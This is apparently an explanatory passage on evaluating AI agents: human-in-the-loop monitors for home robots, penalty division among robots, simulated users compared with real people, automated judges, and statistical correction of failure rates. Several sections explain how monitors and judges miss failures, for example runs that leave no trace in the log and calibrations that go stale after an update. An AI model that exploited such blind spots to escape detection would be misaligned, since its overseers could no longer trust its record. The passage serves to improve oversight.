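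Suppose a home robot needs help in 5 of 1,000 runs. Its monitor catches 4 of the 5 and raises a false alarm in 2% of the other runs. The owner gets about 24 calls, 20 of them unnecessary, which is far less work than watching all 1,000 runs. However, she gets no call about the run the monitor missed. Somebody has to check a sample of the runs without alarms to estimate how many the monitor misses.

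### Dividing a penalty among several robots

Robots can cause harm together even when each one would be harmless alone. For example, one delivery robot parked beside a fire door may leave enough room for people to pass, while two block the door. People can't give feedback on every combination of positions, because ten robots with five possible parking places each have almost ten million.

Saisubramanian describes an extension of metareasoning for this problem. The metareasoner estimates the penalty for the robots' joint actions, then uses credit assignment to divide it among the robots so that each can compute its own policy.

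Suppose the blocked door carries a penalty of 10 and a third robot is waiting harmlessly by the lift. One way to divide the penalty is to calculate how much it would fall without each robot. Removing either parked robot reduces it by 10, and removing the third changes nothing. Scaling these reductions to add up to 10 gives shares of 5, 5 and 0. An equal split would give each robot 3.3 and might make the third leave the lift for no reason.

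Even a sensible division of the penalty can lead to bad plans if the robots don't coordinate. If each robot would lose 3 points by parking elsewhere, both will move, although one would be enough. If each would lose 6 points, neither will move, because 6 is more than its share of 5. The door then stays blocked at a penalty of 10, even though one robot could have cleared it by losing 6.

*Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) instead has the agents learn together, because their side effects interact even though their tasks are independent. Each agent may give up a limited amount of task performance (the slack) to reduce side effects. According to the abstract published by UMass Amherst, this worked better than methods without collaboration in two test domains. The penalties still came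 from models of human feedback, so coordination reduces the number of combinations people must judge, but people still have to judge that a blocked door is bad.

### Rerunning human experiments with AI participants

An evaluator who wants a program to stand in for users needs evidence that it behaves like them. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) looked for such evidence in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* by repeating 12 published human experiments with language models. Their benchmark, HumanStudy-Bench, covers 45 hypotheses about human behaviour that later research on people supported. They tested ten models, each in four versions: with no description of a participant, with an instruction to act as one, with demographic details, and with a life story as well. Each version of each model supplied 6,588 simulated participants.

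The benchmark's Probability Alignment Score measures whether people and models support the same conclusion. In its simplest form, it is

π_h π_a + (1 − π_h)(1 − π_a),

where π_h is the probability that the effect exists given the human data, and π_a is the same probability given the simulated data. If these are 0.95 and 0.9, the score is 0.86. If the simulated data instead give a probability of 0.1, the score is 0.14. Simulated data that leave the question completely open score 0.5, or a third in the version that also distinguishes positive from negative effects.

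The average scores of the 40 combinations of model and description ranged from 0.36 to 0.59, not far from what uninformative data would score. But the models were informative, because they reproduced some human effects well and clearly failed on others. On individual statistical tests, 25% of the scores were above 0.9 and 31% were below 0.1.

In half of the comparisons where people had shown an effect, the simulated participants showed none or the opposite. For example, people tend to prefer a sure option when a choice is described in terms of gains and a risky one when the same choice is described in terms of losses. The models often chose the sure option both times.

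Effect sizes were even less reliable. The best combination scored 0.29 on the Effect Consistency Score, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the simulated effects are no closer to the human ones than unrelated numbers would be. Even when the direction was right, 54% of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the published size. In one study, students thought their peers were 1.71 points more comfortable with campus drinking than they were themselves, while the median simulated gap was 0.63.

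Some of these mismatches may come from problems in the original experiments. The original framing study found an effect of 1.05, but a later analysis estimated it at 0.31. A simulation that matched the later figure would be counted as far off because it is compared with the original. But inflated effects in the original experiments can't explain most of the mismatches, because the models overestimated effects more often than they underestimated them.

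Longer descriptions of the participant did not reliably improve agreement. Telling a model to act as a human participant noticeably improved agreement on 15 hypotheses and worsened it on 15. Demographic details raised the average score by 0.034, and life stories left it about the same. Testers therefore can't assume that a detailed character makes a simulated user realistic.

### Simulated customers and real ones

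Classic psychology experiments give only indirect evidence of how people deal with an agent that rebooks flights. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) directly compared 31 simulated users with 451 people. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which a customer-service agent handles requests to an airline or a shop and a language model normally plays the customer. The people played the customer in the same 165 tasks, with the same agent, and filled in a survey afterwards.

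For each habit, such as expressing frustration, they calculated

2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100,

where M is the simulated users' figure and H the human one. If people showed frustration in 20% of conversations and simulated users in 5%, the score would be 40. The User-Sim Index averages four behavioural scores, a score for the agent's success rate and one for the users' ratings of the agent. The table compares agreement between groups of people with the result of DeepSeek-V3.1, the best simulator.

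| Measure | Between groups of people | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| How they give information | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| How they ask for clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 |

The 16.7-point gap comes mostly from style and ratings. The gap in the agent's success rate is less than four points, so the index overstates the loss for a tester who wants only a rough estimate of that rate.

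However, the errors are systematic. Simulated users were too cooperative, gave all their information at the start and, when the agent made a mistake, changed course instead of objecting. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" that raises success rates above those with people. Such a test might never include annoyed customers, so it could miss that an agent handles them badly.

Better models may not solve this problem. More capable simulators were not reliably more realistic, and four models trained specifically to simulate users or human-like behaviour scored only 46.9 to 67.2. The human participants were also role-playing from written instructions about trips they would never take. Customers whose own flights have been cancelled may be less patient, so the gap between simulated users and real customers could be larger than measured.

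The choice of simulator can change an agent's result too. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate differed by nearly 9 percentage points depending on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer. A company that updates its agent and its simulator at the same time therefore can't attribute a 9-point gain to the agent. Compared with human users in the United States, simulated users had an average calibration error of 15.1 points, so success rates at a given level of difficulty were off by about that much. The paper recommends reporting results with several simulators.

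Existing checks on simulated users can also miss favouritism. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) applied four sets of these checks to simulated users with deliberate defects. None detected a simulator that gave one agent more favourable feedback, although this changed the agents' scores and ranks.

Testing with a single agent can't show whether a simulator inflates results for every agent or only for that one. The index of Zhou and colleagues has this limitation, since all their simulators were paired with the same agent. Before a company uses simulated users to choose between two agents, it should have real people try both and check that the difference between the agents is about the same as with simulated users.

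### Checking an automated judge against people

An automated judge is a language model that grades a run from its record. Testers can check a judge by comparing its ratings with those that people independently gave the same runs. Zhou and colleagues did this using the survey their participants had filled in. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness too high by 55% of the scale and its overall performance too high by 18%.

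A model that plays a user well may not grade well, and vice versa. Among the 16 models in the main comparison, Claude 3 Haiku's ratings were closest to people's, with an average error of about 22% of the scale, but it was among the least realistic simulated customers. A tester who uses one model for both roles therefore needs to check it in both.

Replacing an automated judge with fixed rules is risky. τ-bench counts a task as a success if the database ends in exactly the expected state, and Zhou and colleagues found that this result was largely unrelated to the quality people perceived. A customer may accept a flight other than the expected one, or get the expected flight after a frustrating conversation.

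Agreement between automated judges, such as the four models that graded ODCV-Bench, doesn't show that users would agree with them. Suppose a robot soaks a socket in 10 of 100 runs, and only 4 of these leave any trace in its log. Two judges that read the log both flag those 4 runs and accept the other 96, so they agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1. They also agree with the robot's owner, who would flag all 10, in 94% of cases, even though they miss six of the ten soaked sockets.

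Models can also share a bias when the evidence is complete. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback than people did.

### Correcting a failure rate with 800 human judgements

A judge doesn't have to be perfect if the tester knows how often it errs. Suppose a company has records of 10,000 runs and a judge that flags 70% of the failures and, by mistake, 4% of the good runs. (All numbers in this example are invented.)

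| True failure rate | Failures flagged | Good runs flagged | Failure rate according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 | 396 | 4.7% |
| 5% | 350 | 380 | 7.3% |
| 20% | 1,400 | 320 | 17.2% |

The same judge overstates a good agent's failure rate and understates a bad one's. One agent fails 20 times as often as another, but the ratio is less than four in the judge's figures. More runs would make these figures more precise but would not correct the judge's error.

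If s is the share of failures the judge flags, f the share of good runs it flags and q the share of all runs it flags, the true failure rate is

θ = (q − f) / (s − f).

With 7.3% of runs flagged, this gives (0.073 − 0.04) / (0.70 − 0.04), or 5%. But the company doesn't know s and f until people have rated some runs.

It can estimate the failure rate directly by having people rate random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged runs. Of the 10,000 runs, the judge flagged 730 and accepted 9,270. Suppose people rate 200 of the flagged runs and find 96 real failures, or 48%. They also rate 600 of the accepted runs and find 10 failures, or 1.7%. The corrected failure rate is

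0.073 × 0.48 + 0.927 × 0.017 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%, with a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points at 95% confidence. The accepted runs contribute almost a third of this figure. A company that had people review only the flagged runs would have put the failure rate at 3.5%.

The judge only halves the work of rating runs. Without it, people would have to rate about 1,600 randomly chosen runs, instead of 800, for the same precision. With a judge that flagged 95% of failures and only 1% of good runs, the same 800 ratings would reduce the margin of error to about half a point.

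### When the correction goes out of date

The company can't reuse the old values of s and f after an update, because the judge's errors depend on what the agent does. Suppose the new version fails in 10% of runs, twice as often as before, but its logs contain fewer traces of failure, so the judge flags only 35% of the failures. It then flags 350 failures and 360 good runs, or 7.1% of all runs, which looks like a slight improvement on the earlier 7.3%. Correcting with the old values makes the error worse, giving an estimated failure rate of 4.7%, less than half the true rate.

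Having people check a small new sample of runs would reveal the problem. Among 100 runs the judge accepted, they would now find about seven failures on average, up from one or two. The company could check 100 accepted runs after every update and repeat the full calibration only if the number of failures has clearly risen. A new type of home or task needs the same check.

The human raters' mistakes also carry over into the correction. If the raters read only the same logs as the judge, they will miss the same soaked sockets, and the corrected rate will be too low however many runs they rate. Someone therefore has to inspect the kitchen itself for at least part of the sample.
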